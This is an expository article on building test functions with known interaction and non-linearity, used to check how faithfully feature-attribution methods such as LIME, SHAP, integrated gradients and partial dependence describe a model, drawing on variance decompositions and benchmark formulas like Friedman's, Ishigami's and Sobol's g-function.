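# Test functions with adjustable interaction and non-linearity for evaluating feature-attribution methods

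## Why explanation methods are tested on functions with known structure

Feature-attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a weight, a number for how much the feature contributed to that output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. For one patient, sneezing and headache have positive weights because they pushed the prediction towards flu, and the absence of fatigue has a negative weight because it pushed the prediction away. A doctor can compare these weights with her own knowledge of flu to decide whether to rely on the prediction.

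The doctor's decision depends on how accurately the attribution lists the features the model used. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, as opposed to how plausible it looks to people. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome. A model trained on such data might rely largely on the ID number, and an attribution listing only textbook symptoms would then falsely reassure the doctor.

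Researchers often check whether an explanation method is faithful by applying it to a test function, whose structure they chose in advance, and seeing whether the method recovers that structure. They do this both because of how these methods work and because the methods have been hard to evaluate on real models.

### How the methods arrive at their numbers

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, generates many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. The user has to choose how quickly the weight falls with distance.

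SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes a calculation that starts from the model's average prediction, adds the features' actual values one at a time, and records how much the prediction changes at each step. A feature's SHAP value is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders. Features not yet added usually take values from a sample of other cases, called the background data.

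Partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman described in 2001, works on one feature at a time. The analyst sets that feature to a chosen value in every row of the data, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the model's outputs. Repeating this over a range of values produces a curve. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) uses the curve's height at a single case's feature value as the feature's attribution for that case.

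The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) defines gradient times input as the derivative of the model's output with respect to a feature, multiplied by the feature's value. The method therefore needs access to the model's derivatives and depends on the derivative at only one point.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposed integrated gradients, which averages the model's slope with respect to each feature along a straight line from a baseline to the input under study. The baseline is an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. The method multiplies each feature's average slope by how much that feature changes along the line. The results add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the two ends.

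### No answer key

A bank that scores loan applicants eventually learns who repaid, so it can check its model's predictions. It never learns how much income actually contributed to an applicant's score, so it cannot check an attribution of 0.12 in the same way. This might not matter much if all attribution methods agreed, but they give different figures for the same score.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work, and 21 of them had often seen methods conflict over the same prediction. The researchers then ran six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed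 closely when applied to large patches of each image (a rank correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a pixel-by-pixel correlation of 0.001. In a follow-up study of how practitioners choose between conflicting methods, 86% of responses described an arbitrary rule, such as going with a favourite method, or no rule at all.

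Some of this conflict arises between methods that each compute their own quantity correctly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method builds in choices about what to compare the input with and what it means for a feature to be absent. In SHAP, for instance, the absent features can take values chosen regardless of the known features, or values typical of cases that share the known features. The two versions are guaranteed to match only if the features are statistically independent.

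Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that an explanation is correct. *XALIGN* (2026) compares LIME and two versions of SHAP on German credit data, and treats convergence as a sign that a pattern is not an artefact of one technique. That is reasonable, but methods that alter the input in similar ways can share an error.

Researchers have tried to evaluate explanations without knowing the correct ones, for example by deleting the features that an explanation ranks highest and measuring how far the model's output falls. However, each deleted value must be replaced with another, which can produce an input unlike anything in the data. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) cite a review that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics, along with several studies that found widely used ones unreliable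 and unstable across experimental settings. They attribute these problems to the lack of an external reference.

### Annotations, controlled data and known formulas

Testers lack a ground truth, meaning the attribution they would take as correct when scoring a method. Carmichael and Scheirer distinguish three kinds of check that supply one: human annotation, controlled data, and a model whose formula the tester knows.

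In an annotation check, people mark what they consider important and the tester compares the explanation with their marks. In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues did this for chest X-rays with seven methods that highlight regions of an image. All seven performed significantly worse than radiologists, according to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026). The highlighting may misrepresent the model, or it may accurately represent a model that relies on something other than what radiologists look at. An annotation check measures plausibility, so it cannot show which is the case.

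In a controlled-data check, the tester generates data from a known formula (the true function), trains a model on them, and expects the explanation to reflect that formula. However, the fitted model can differ from the true function. Suppose the true function is 3x₁ + 2x₂ and training produces 2.5x₁ + 2.4x₂, which may predict nearly as well. For the input (2, 4), x₁ and x₂ contribute 6 and 8 to the true function, but 5 and 9.6 to the fitted model. Scoring against the true function therefore penalizes a method that describes the fitted model correctly, with 5 and 9.6, and gives full marks to one that describes it incorrectly, with 6 and 8.

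Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier in effect learned to detect snow. An explanation that highlights the snow describes the fitted model correctly, even though snow is not what makes an animal a wolf. Such explanations also helped people judge the classifier. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted it before seeing them and 3 did afterwards.

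A model can predict well without learning the structure of the data. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies the same explanation method to models whose predictions agree and finds that their SHAP attributions still differ. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) criticize benchmarks that derive the correct attributions from the data, because an imperfectly trained model may not match them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues hold that an explanation should describe the fitted model, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation. That seems the right choice for judging faithfulness, but someone who wants to learn about the subject of the data needs a good model as well as a good explanation.

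In a white-box check, the tester explains a model whose formula is known, so the ground truth comes from the model being explained. The paper that introduced LIME reports an early example, with logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words to classify any one product review. Each explanation method was scored on the share of those words it found, and LIME found over 90% on average. This score measures only whether a method identifies the features the model used, so a method could score well while getting the size of every feature's contribution wrong. Carmichael and Scheirer use a stricter test that compares a method's output with the exact contributions, which requires a formula that splits into a sum of known parts.

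### A weighted sum and exclusive-or

The simplest such formula is a weighted sum, such as f = 3x₁ + 2x₂. At the input (2, 4) the output is 14, with 6 from x₁ and 8 from x₂. Gradient times input gives these values because the slopes are 3 and 2 everywhere. Integrated gradients averages a constant slope, so it gives the same result with a baseline of zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that on any linear model both methods coincide with occlusion, which sets one feature to zero and records the change in output. For SHAP, the order of adding features makes no difference here, and Lundberg and Lee give the value as the coefficient times the feature's difference from its mean, which is again 6 and 8 if both means are zero. Partial dependence gives the same values under that condition. LIME recovers the coefficients 3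 and 2, which give 6 and 8 when multiplied by the inputs, though they shrink somewhat if the fit includes a penalty.

The methods differ on this function only if they use different reference points. If x₁ has a mean of 1, SHAP assigns it 3 × (2 − 1) = 3. Integrated gradients assigns the same value when its baseline is the mean, by the formula in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024). Using the wrong ground truth can also create an apparent difference. Carmichael and Scheirer criticise earlier studies that took the raw coefficients as the ground truth for LIME and SHAP. In the example, the coefficients rank x₁ first and the contributions rank x₂ first, so scoring against the coefficients would penalise SHAP for a correct ranking.

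A linear test, which Lee and colleagues include in their benchmark as a simple baseline, can catch a broken implementation. But it can't distinguish a method that evaluates the model at a single point from one that evaluates it over a wide range, because a linear function has the same slopes everywhere. Curvature in one feature is enough to distinguish some of these methods. If x₁² replaces 3x₁, moving x₁ from 0 to 2 adds 4 to the output. Integrated gradients from zero returns 4, but gradient times input returns 8, because the slope at 2 is greater than the average slope between 0 and 2. With zero as the reference point, 4 is the undisputed answer because x₁ still acts alone.

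Exclusive-or removes that certainty. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Its formula is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The last term is an interaction because it depends on both features jointly and no sum of one-feature terms can replace it. If the four possible inputs are equally likely, all the variation in the output comes from the interaction, and knowing one input alone does not help predict the output. At (1, 1), where the output is 0, the definitions give the following.

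| Method | Treatment of absent features | Attribution to each input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | none needed | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | baseline (0, 0) | 0 |
| SHAP | set to 0 | 0 |
| SHAP | average over the four inputs | −¼ |
| Partial dependence, minus the average output | average over the four inputs | 0 |
| LIME, fitted to the four inputs | none needed | from 0 (wide neighbourhood) to −1 (narrow) |

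The zeros in the SHAP row come from cancellation. Whichever input is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other lowers it back to 0, so each input's contributions of +1 and −1 average to zero. Partial dependence is flat at ½ for both inputs, so a reader of the two curves would conclude that neither feature matters, even though the output depends entirely on those two features. The gradient figures depend on a further assumption about how the function behaves between 0 and 1, because exclusive-or is defined only at those two values. A neural network with the same four outputs could have quite different gradients.

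Better estimation would not remove the conflict, because two natural requirements for attributions are incompatible here. The first is that each attribution equals the change in output when that feature is set to zero. The second is that the two attributions sum to the change when both features are set to zero. At (1, 1), the single changes are −1 and −1 but the joint change is 0, so no pair of numbers meets both requirements. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* traces this difficulty to giving each feature a single value. Calling one row of the table correct therefore requires first choosing a definition of contribution, and researchers disagree about which to choose.

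Less contrived interactions occur in ordinary models. In the product-review test, one of the methods compared with LIME removed words one at a time and measured the change in the prediction. It did about as well as a gradient-based method on logistic regression, which adds up the contributions of individual words. With the same reviews, it did substantially worse on decision trees because, according to Ribeiro and colleagues, changing a single feature often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged.

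## How interaction and non-linearity are defined and measured

To increase a function's interaction in steps, a tester needs to measure that interaction. The chapter *Feature Interaction* in Christoph Molnar's book *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives the example of a model that predicts house prices from size and location.

| | Small house | Big house |
|---|---|---|
| Bad location | 150,000 | 250,000 |
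| Good location | 200,000 | 400,000 |

*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) defines two features as interacting if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. For example, size and location interact if being big adds 100,000 to a house's price in a bad location and 200,000 in a good one. If two features do not interact, the function is a sum of two parts, one that does not depend on the first feature and one that does not depend on the second.

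This definition determines whether an interaction exists, but the sizes of the main effects depend on the starting point. The chapter starts from the small house in a bad location and adds 100,000 for size and 50,000 for location, which leaves an interaction of 100,000 for the big house in a good location. An analyst could instead start from that big house and subtract 200,000 for being small and 150,000 for a bad location, which gives 50,000 for the small house in a bad location. Its actual price is 150,000, so the interaction of 100,000 now belongs to the small house, and both main effects are larger than before.

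### Shares of variance

Functional ANOVA, also known as the Hoeffding decomposition after Wassily Hoeffding's paper of 1948, measures every effect from an average, so the analyst does not have to choose a starting house. It splits a function into a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair of features, and so on up to a term for all of them:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

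The constant f₀ is the average output. The main effect fⱼ is the average output at a given value of xⱼ, minus f₀. The pair term fⱼₖ is the average output at given values of xⱼ and xₖ, minus f₀ and the two main effects. Higher-order terms follow the same pattern.

If the four kinds of house are equally common, the average price is 250,000. Size adds or subtracts 75,000, and location adds or subtracts 50,000. The interaction adds 25,000 for the big house in a good location and the small house in a bad one, and subtracts 25,000 for the other two.

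Many other splits would add up to the right prices, because an analyst can always move an amount from one term to another. If the features are independent, the Hoeffding terms are the only ones that average to zero over each of their own features. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) proposes a different condition. Under it, a feature's partial dependence curve equals its main effect plus the constant, and an analyst can also calculate SHAP values from the terms. Hoeffding's main effects plus the constant also equal the partial dependence curves when the features are independent.

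Because the terms average to zero in this way, they are orthogonal, meaning the product of any two different terms also averages to zero. The variances of the terms therefore add up to the variance of the function. With prices in thousands, size contributes 75² = 5,625, location 50² = 2,500 and the interaction 25² = 625, for a total of 8,750.

Dividing each contribution by the total gives the Sobol indices, which Ilya Sobol introduced in 1993. They sum to one, so *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) treats them as percentages of the variance. For the houses, they are 64% for size, 29% for location and 7% for the interaction. A feature's first-order index measures its main effect alone. Its total index, which Homma and Saltelli added later, also includes every interaction that involves the feature, so it is 71% for size and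 36% for location. The total indices add up to 107% because summing them counts interactions more than once, as *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) notes.

The sum of the total indices, here 1.07, is the mean dimension, which *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (2022) uses to measure the average size of interactions. An additive function has a mean dimension of exactly 1, so any excess comes from interactions. The product of three independent features with zero means has a mean dimension of 3, because all its variance comes from a single three-way term.

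The features need not follow a particular distribution, but they must be independent. If they are correlated, the sum also includes covariances between the terms, as in the extended decomposition of *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011).

### The additive share

Adding up the first-order indices gives the fraction of a function's variance that needs no interaction, 93% for the house prices. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, write this additive share as

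R²_add = 1 − E[(f − f_add)²] / Var(f)

where f_add is the average output plus each feature's partial dependence curve, shifted to have a mean of zero. They prove that when the features are independent, no other additive function comes closer to f in mean squared error.

When the features are independent, averaging f over the data with xⱼ fixed gives the same result as averaging only over cases that have that value of xⱼ. The shifted partial dependence curve is therefore the Hoeffding main effect fⱼ, and f differs from f_add only by the interaction terms. For any additive function a, the error f − a is the sum of the additive function f_add − a and the interaction terms. Each interaction term averages to zero when any single feature is fixed, so it is orthogonal to every function of one feature. The mean squared error is therefore E[(f_add − a)²] plus the variance of the interactions. Only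 the first term depends on a, and it is zero when a equals f_add, so f_add minimizes the error.

Rescaling the curves therefore cannot improve the fit. Selbæk and Hammer checked this on five synthetic datasets with independent features by fitting a coefficient to each curve and measuring the change in R² on new data. The change was at most 0.4% for gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines, but the fit became 1.5% to 4.1% worse for random forests. The theorem concerns exact averages, and coefficients fitted to a finite sample can give a worse fit than the unscaled curves. Curves built from SHAP values reproduced the models slightly less well than partial dependence curves on all five datasets, with R² lower by 0.005 on average.

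The additive share makes it possible to distinguish a poor explanation from a function that one-feature curves cannot describe. If the share is 0.6, curves that reproduce 58% of the function's variance are nearly as good as possible. This limit applies only to explanations in which a feature's contribution depends on that feature alone. A feature's SHAP value can change with the other features, so the SHAP values for a single case always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, however strong the interactions.

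### Interaction strength and the H-statistic

*Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) had already proposed a nearly equivalent measure, called interaction strength (IAS). IAS is the error from approximating a model by the sum of its main effects, divided by the error from approximating it by its average prediction. With squared error, this is 1 − R², where R² measures how well the summed main effects fit the model's own predictions.

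The main effects are calculated with accumulated local effects (ALE). For cases near each value of a feature, ALE averages how much the output changes when the feature moves slightly, then adds up these averages along the feature's range. When the features are independent, ALE and partial dependence give the same main effects, so IAS is one minus the additive share.

Molnar and colleagues calculated IAS for several models on four datasets. Linear and additive models scored 0, as expected. Random forests scored 0.06 on bike rentals, 0.10 on Boston house prices, 0.25 on superconductivity and 0.30 on the ages of abalone. In a separate search for models that predict wine quality on a scale from 0 to 10, the most accurate model had an average error of 0.41 and an IAS of 0.64. Among models with an IAS of at most 0.2, the lowest average error was 0.52. These figures correspond only roughly to additive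 shares because real features are usually correlated. Still, they suggest that a test limited to weak interactions would leave out some useful models.

*midr* (2025) describes a newer method, Iwasawa and Matsumori's Maximum Interpretation Decomposition, which fits the terms instead of calculating them from averages. It selects the terms, up to a chosen order, that minimise the "uninterpreted variation ratio", which is closely related to IAS. With order one, the result is by construction the best additive fit.

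IAS combines interactions of every order into one number. If the features are independent with zero means, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃ both have an IAS of 1, although their mean dimensions are 2 and 3. IAS also does not indicate which features interact.

Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic does. For a pair of features, it starts from the model's average output with both features fixed, which is a surface instead of a curve, and subtracts the two separate partial dependence curves. All three have their means removed first. The statistic compares what remains with the surface itself, summing over the data:

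H²ⱼₖ = Σ (PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ)² / Σ PDⱼₖ²

With independent features, this is the variance of the pair's interaction divided by the variance of the two features' individual effects plus their interaction. For a function of only two features, it equals one minus the additive share, so it is again 0.07 for the house prices.

With more features, H² and the additive share can differ greatly. In f = 10x₁ + x₂x₃, for example, where the features are independent with zero means and unit variances, H² for x₂ and x₃ is 1, the highest possible value here, because these two features act only through their interaction. Yet the interaction accounts for only 1/101 of the variance of f, and the additive share is 0.99. H² is high because its denominator is the variance of the pair's joint effect, not of f. When this denominator is small, H² can also exaggerate estimation noise. On one set of simulated data,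 *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) found that the H-statistic ranked two pairs of irrelevant features above the real interaction.

Friedman and Popescu recommend the original denominator of H² for finding weak interactions as well as influential ones, and the variance of the whole function for finding only influential ones. If the features are independent, dividing by the variance of the whole function makes H² equal to the Sobol index of the pair. *Feature Interaction* suggests omitting the denominator, which gives the interaction in the units of the output.

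Another H-statistic measures the interaction between one feature and all the others. It already divides by the variance of the whole function, and with independent features it equals the feature's total index minus its first-order index. It therefore cannot exceed one minus the additive share, and it reaches that limit only if the feature takes part in every interaction. For x₂ in the example above, it is 1/101.

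### Why a coefficient is not enough

The coefficient of a product term might seem a simpler measure of interaction than any of these. Consider

f = x₁ + x₂ + c·x₁x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and both have mean m and variance 1. Writing each feature as its mean plus a deviation, x₁ = m + z₁ and x₂ = m + z₂, and multiplying out gives

f = (2m + cm²) + (1 + cm)z₁ + (1 + cm)z₂ + c·z₁z₂

In the Hoeffding decomposition, the main effects have a combined variance of 2(1 + cm)² and the interaction has a variance of c². This holds for any independent features with mean m and unit variance, whether or not they are normal. With c fixed at 1, the mean alone determines the interaction's share of the variance.

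| Mean of both features | Additive variance | Interaction variance | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 32 | 1 | 1/33 |

When x₂ stays close to 3, the product x₁x₂ behaves much like 3x₁, so most of its variation appears as a main effect. The interaction is only the product of the two features' deviations from their means. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) likewise gives the interaction from a term c·xᵢxⱼ in a single case as c(xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ), where μᵢ and μⱼ are the means.

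The function with c = 1 has an output of 14 at the input (2, 4), but the split of this output between main effects and interaction depends on the feature means. If both features have mean 0, the main effects contribute 2 and 4 and the interaction contributes 8. If both have mean 1, the constant is 3, the main effects contribute 2 and 6, and the interaction contributes 3.

Exclusive-or is another instance of this function, with c = −2. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, m is ½, so 1 + cm is zero and the partial dependence curves are flat. If each input is instead 1 in 90% of cases, the main effects are no longer zero and the interaction's share of the variance falls from 100% to 22%.

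The interaction's share of the total variance also depends on the spread of the features. If c = 1 and m = 0 again, but both features have a standard deviation s, the main effects have a combined variance of 2s² and the interaction has a variance of s⁴. The interaction's share is then 2/3 for s = 2, but only 0.5% for s = 0.1. Specifying how much interaction a benchmark contains therefore requires both its formula and the distribution of its inputs.

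### Curvature and interaction

A function can be curved without containing any interaction. For positive inputs, log(x₁x₂) equals log x₁ + log x₂, which is curved in both features but additive, since doubling x₁ adds log 2 whatever the value of x₂. By contrast, the product x₁x₂ is linear in x₁ for any fixed x₂, but its slope is x₂, so the features interact.

A simple measure of non-linearity is the fraction of variance left over by the best linear fit, 1 − R²_lin, where the fit is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. This fraction includes both curvature and interaction. For independent standard normal features, x₁² and x₁x₂ both score 1, because the best linear fit explains none of their variance. The additive share, R²_add, separates the two effects and divides a function's variance into three parts: R²_lin is linear, R²_add − R²_lin is curvature in single features, and 1 − R²_add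 is interaction.

Friedman and Popescu made this kind of comparison with trained models. They generated 5,000 cases from a function of eight features and added 92 irrelevant features. The function contained a three-way interaction, a two-way interaction, one strongly curved main effect and two linear main effects. In estimating the true function, a linear model had a scaled error of 0.58, an additive model 0.43, and a model with interactions 0.18, so most of the improvement came from the interactions. On the Boston housing data, where they could measure error only against observed prices, the errors were 0.49, 0.37 and 0.33, so most of the improvement came from curvature.

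Selbæk and Hammer report a more even split across real datasets. They scored models by the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, and the average scores were 0.883 for a linear model, 0.900 for an additive one and 0.917 for the unrestricted models. Such comparisons also depend on noise and on how well each model learned. When the formula is known, the tester can calculate the three shares directly.

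Like the interaction share, the measure of non-linearity depends on the distribution of the inputs. For a normal feature x with mean m and unit variance, the best straight-line fit leaves 2/(4m² + 2) of the variance of x² unexplained. This fraction is 100% when m is 0 but about 5% when m is 3, because the data then cover a section of the parabola that is almost straight.

The variance-based measure of non-linearity also misses small, rapid changes in a function. An example is f = x + 0.1 sin(100x), where x is a standard normal feature. The sine term accounts for only 0.5% of the variance, so the function is almost linear by this measure. But its slope ranges from −9 to 11, so gradient times input can give a contribution with the wrong sign. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero always gives a contribution within 0.1 of x. Two functions with the same share of non-linearity can therefore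 test a gradient-based method very differently.

Molnar and colleagues instead measure curvature by main effect complexity, the number of parameters needed to approximate each feature's ALE curve with straight segments. They average this number over the features, giving more weight to those whose curves vary most. A straight line scores 1. In their results, complexity and IAS vary separately. An additive boosted model of Boston house prices had a complexity of 2.5 and no interaction, while a support vector machine trained on the abalone data had a complexity of 1.0 and an IAS of 0.12. Main effect complexity would not detect the ripple either, because the approximation is allowed to miss up to 5% of a curve's variance.

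### The scale of the output

Whether features interact also depends on the scale of the output. Many classifiers add up evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a positive case to that of a negative one, and then convert the sum to a probability. Suppose the log-odds are −4 + 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is additive, and each feature is 0 or 1. The probability is 0.02 with neither feature present, 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both, so adding the second feature raises it almost four times as much as adding the first. If the four inputs are equally likely, 14% of the variance in the probability comes from interaction. With a constant of −2 instead of −4, the probabilities are 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88, so the two increases are equal and the features don't interact on the probability scale either.

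Epidemiologists face the same choice when they study whether two risk factors act together. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) explains that an interaction term in a linear model of probability measures how far the combined effect departs from the sum of the separate effects, whereas in a model of log-risk or log-odds it measures the departure from their product.

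Suppose the baseline risk of a disease is 1%, one factor doubles it, and another triples it. If people with both factors have a risk of 6%, the effects multiply exactly and there is no interaction in the log-risk. Adding the separate increases to the baseline would give only 4%, so there is an interaction in the risk itself. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves that whenever both factors raise the risk, effects that multiply exactly are more than additive, and effects that add exactly are less than multiplicative. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) accordingly defines the absence of interaction separately for differences in probability, log-risk and log-odds.

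In a neural network, converting scores to probabilities can create much of the interaction. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020) examined the outputs of a network that classifies images of digits, before and after softmax, the final step that turns the network's ten scores into probabilities. For the pixels most involved in interactions, softmax introduced much of the interaction, but not all of it. The scores before softmax consisted largely of main effects and two-way interactions.

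Selbæk and Hammer generate synthetic classification data with a chosen additive share of the variance in the log-odds, but they explain the trained models' probabilities, for which the share can differ. They avoided log-odds because random forests assign some cases a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which makes the log-odds infinite. These probabilities can be replaced with slightly less extreme ones, but the variance of the log-odds then depends largely on how close the replacements are to 0 or 1. On a dataset where 60% of the predictions were at the extremes, the estimated additive share was −2.11, although a true share of variance cannot be negative.

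## Building functions with adjustable interaction and non-linearity

Testers can reuse a published formula, mix an additive part with an interacting part in chosen proportions, or have a program assemble formulas at random. Only mixing lets them set the shares of variance directly. With a published or random formula, they have to calculate the shares afterwards, and the results can be far from what the formula suggests.

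### Published formulas

Jerome Friedman introduced a popular test function in 1991, in a paper on regression with splines:

f = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅

The inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Friedman's data also included five dummy features, which don't affect the function. The only interaction is between x₁ and x₂. The sine term that contains it accounts for 47% of the variance of f, but increasing x₁ usually raises the sine whatever the value of x₂, so 84% of that term's variance comes from the main effects of x₁ and x₂. The interaction accounts for only 7% of the variance of f, so a method that ignores interactions could do well on this function.

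The Ishigami function, which Ishigami and Homma published in 1990, contains an input with no main effect at all:

f = sin x₁ + a sin² x₂ + b x₃⁴ sin x₁

The Ishigami function's inputs are independent and uniform between −π and π, and the usual settings are a = 7 and b = 0.1. x₃ appears only as a multiplier of sin x₁, which averages zero, so fixing x₃ at any value leaves the average output unchanged.

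The average of x₃⁴ is π⁴/5, or 19.48, so averaging over x₃ reduces the two terms in sin x₁ to (1 + 0.1 × 19.48) sin x₁ = 2.948 sin x₁. The variance of sin x₁ is ½, so the main effect of x₁ has a variance of 2.948²/2 = 4.35. The main effect of x₂ has a variance of 7²/8 = 6.13. The remaining term, 0.1(x₃⁴ − 19.48) sin x₁, is the interaction of x₁ and x₃ and has a variance of 3.37. The total variance is 13.84, of which the main effect of x₁ contributes 31%, the main effect of x₂ 44% and the interaction 24%.

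Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, lists the same first-order indices, 0.314 for x₁, 0.442 for x₂ and 0 for x₃, and uses them to check estimates from trained models. These values are exact for the formula, but a model trained on its output can have different ones. Random forests trained on 1,000 cases gave average indices of 0.432 for x₁ and 0.380 for x₂. Vannucci concludes that all three types of model in the study ranked the inputs correctly, but the random forest averages wrongly rank x₁ above x₂.

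Raising the constant a adds curvature in x₂ without adding interaction. Raising the constant b from zero adds interaction, but it also enlarges the main effect of x₁ because x₃⁴ has a positive average. The interaction's share of the variance therefore never exceeds 64%, however large b becomes.

In Sobol's g-function every input interacts with every other. *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019) gives it as a product over d inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1:

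f = ∏ (|4xᵢ − 2| + aᵢ) / (1 + aᵢ)

Each factor is V-shaped, with mean 1 and variance 1/(3(1 + aᵢ)²). The constant aᵢ sets the importance of input i. The factor ranges from 0 to 2 when aᵢ = 0, but only from 0.99 to 1.01 when aᵢ = 99.

If every aᵢ is 0, each factor has a variance of 1/3 and a mean square of 4/3. The inputs are independent, so the mean square of the product is (4/3)^d and its variance is (4/3)^d − 1. The main effect of each input has a variance of 1/3, which makes the additive share

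R²_add = (d/3) / ((4/3)^d − 1)

The additive share is 6/7 (86%) for two inputs and 30% for eight. Interactions account for the remaining 14% and 70%. Each new input adds one main effect but doubles the number of possible combinations of inputs, so interactions dominate when d is large.

The constants matter as much as the number of inputs. The 2019 study used eight inputs with constants rising from 0 to 50, and with those values interactions account for only 11% of the variance. No finite constant removes an input completely, because the formula gives a contribution of exactly zero only in the limit of an infinite aᵢ. Vannucci nevertheless describes the four least important of eight inputs as having exactly zero contribution. A tester who needs true dummy features has to add inputs that the formula leaves out.

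The three-way split from the previous section shows how different these functions are. The percentages follow from the formulas and are rounded.

| Function | Linear | Curvature | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman, 1991 | 75% | 17% | 7% |
| Ishigami, a = 7 and b = 0.1 | 19% | 57% | 24% |
| g-function, 2 inputs, all aᵢ = 0 | 0% | 86% | 14% |
| g-function, 8 inputs, all aᵢ = 0 | 0% | 30% | 70% |

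If a method does well on Friedman's function and badly on Ishigami's, we cannot tell from these two results alone whether the extra curvature or the extra interaction caused the failure.

### Datasets for testing feature selection

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced L2X in *Learning to Explain*. The method trains a neural network to select, for each case, the few features that carry the most information about a model's output. To test it, they needed data in which they knew the relevant features of every case, so they built four two-class datasets with ten features each. The features are independent and standard normal, except for the switch feature in the last dataset.

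*Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (2022) gives the probability of the positive class in these datasets as 1/(1 + g), where g is the exponential of a formula. The log-odds are therefore the negative of this formula, and the sign change does not affect the shares of variance. The shares below are for the log-odds.

| Dataset | Formula | Linear | Curvature | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
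| Exclusive-or | x₁x₂ | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Orange skin | x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² − 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Additive | −100 sin(2x₁) + 2\|x₂\| + x₃ + exp(−x₄) | 15% | 85% | 0% |
| Switch | orange skin on x₂ to x₅, or additive on x₆ to x₉, depending on x₁ | 7% | 43% | 50% |

The first dataset is a smooth version of exclusive-or, since the class depends on whether x₁ and x₂ have the same sign.

The orange-skin data are named for their positive cases, which lie around a sphere in four dimensions. Each feature adds its own square to the log-odds, so a method limited to additive functions could describe the log-odds perfectly, even though a sphere looks like a joint property of its coordinates. Converting the log-odds to probabilities creates interaction between the features.

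In the additive dataset, the coefficient of 100 makes x₁ account for 99.9% of the variance in the log-odds, but Chen and colleagues count all four features as relevant. A selection method that returns x₁ and three irrelevant features would get one of four right, even though x₁ has nearly all the effect on the class. The datasets list the relevant features, which is enough to score a selection, but they don't specify how much attribution each feature should receive.

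In the switch dataset, the relevant features differ between cases. The first feature is drawn from one of two normal distributions, centred at 3 and −3, and the choice of distribution determines which formula applies. Five features matter in any one case and nine matter overall. Both formulas are sums of one-feature terms, so the log-odds contain only pairwise interactions, each between the switch and one other feature. Chen and colleagues assign the orange-skin formula to the distribution centred at 3 in one sentence and to the one centred at −3 in another, so anyone rebuilding the data has to choose between the two.

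Jinsung Yoon and colleagues also used data with a switch to test INVASE, a related selection method they published in 2019. According to *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), both methods tend to leave the switch out of their selections. On three such datasets, L2X selected it in 24%, 31% and 62% of cases. The selecting network receives the switch as an input, so it can use the switch to choose the right other features without selecting the switch itself. A second network, which predicts the class from the selected features, can then detect which formula applies by which features it receives. Good predictions therefore do not show that the selection is complete, and a tester who did not know the formula would miss the omission.

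### A family with a control for interaction

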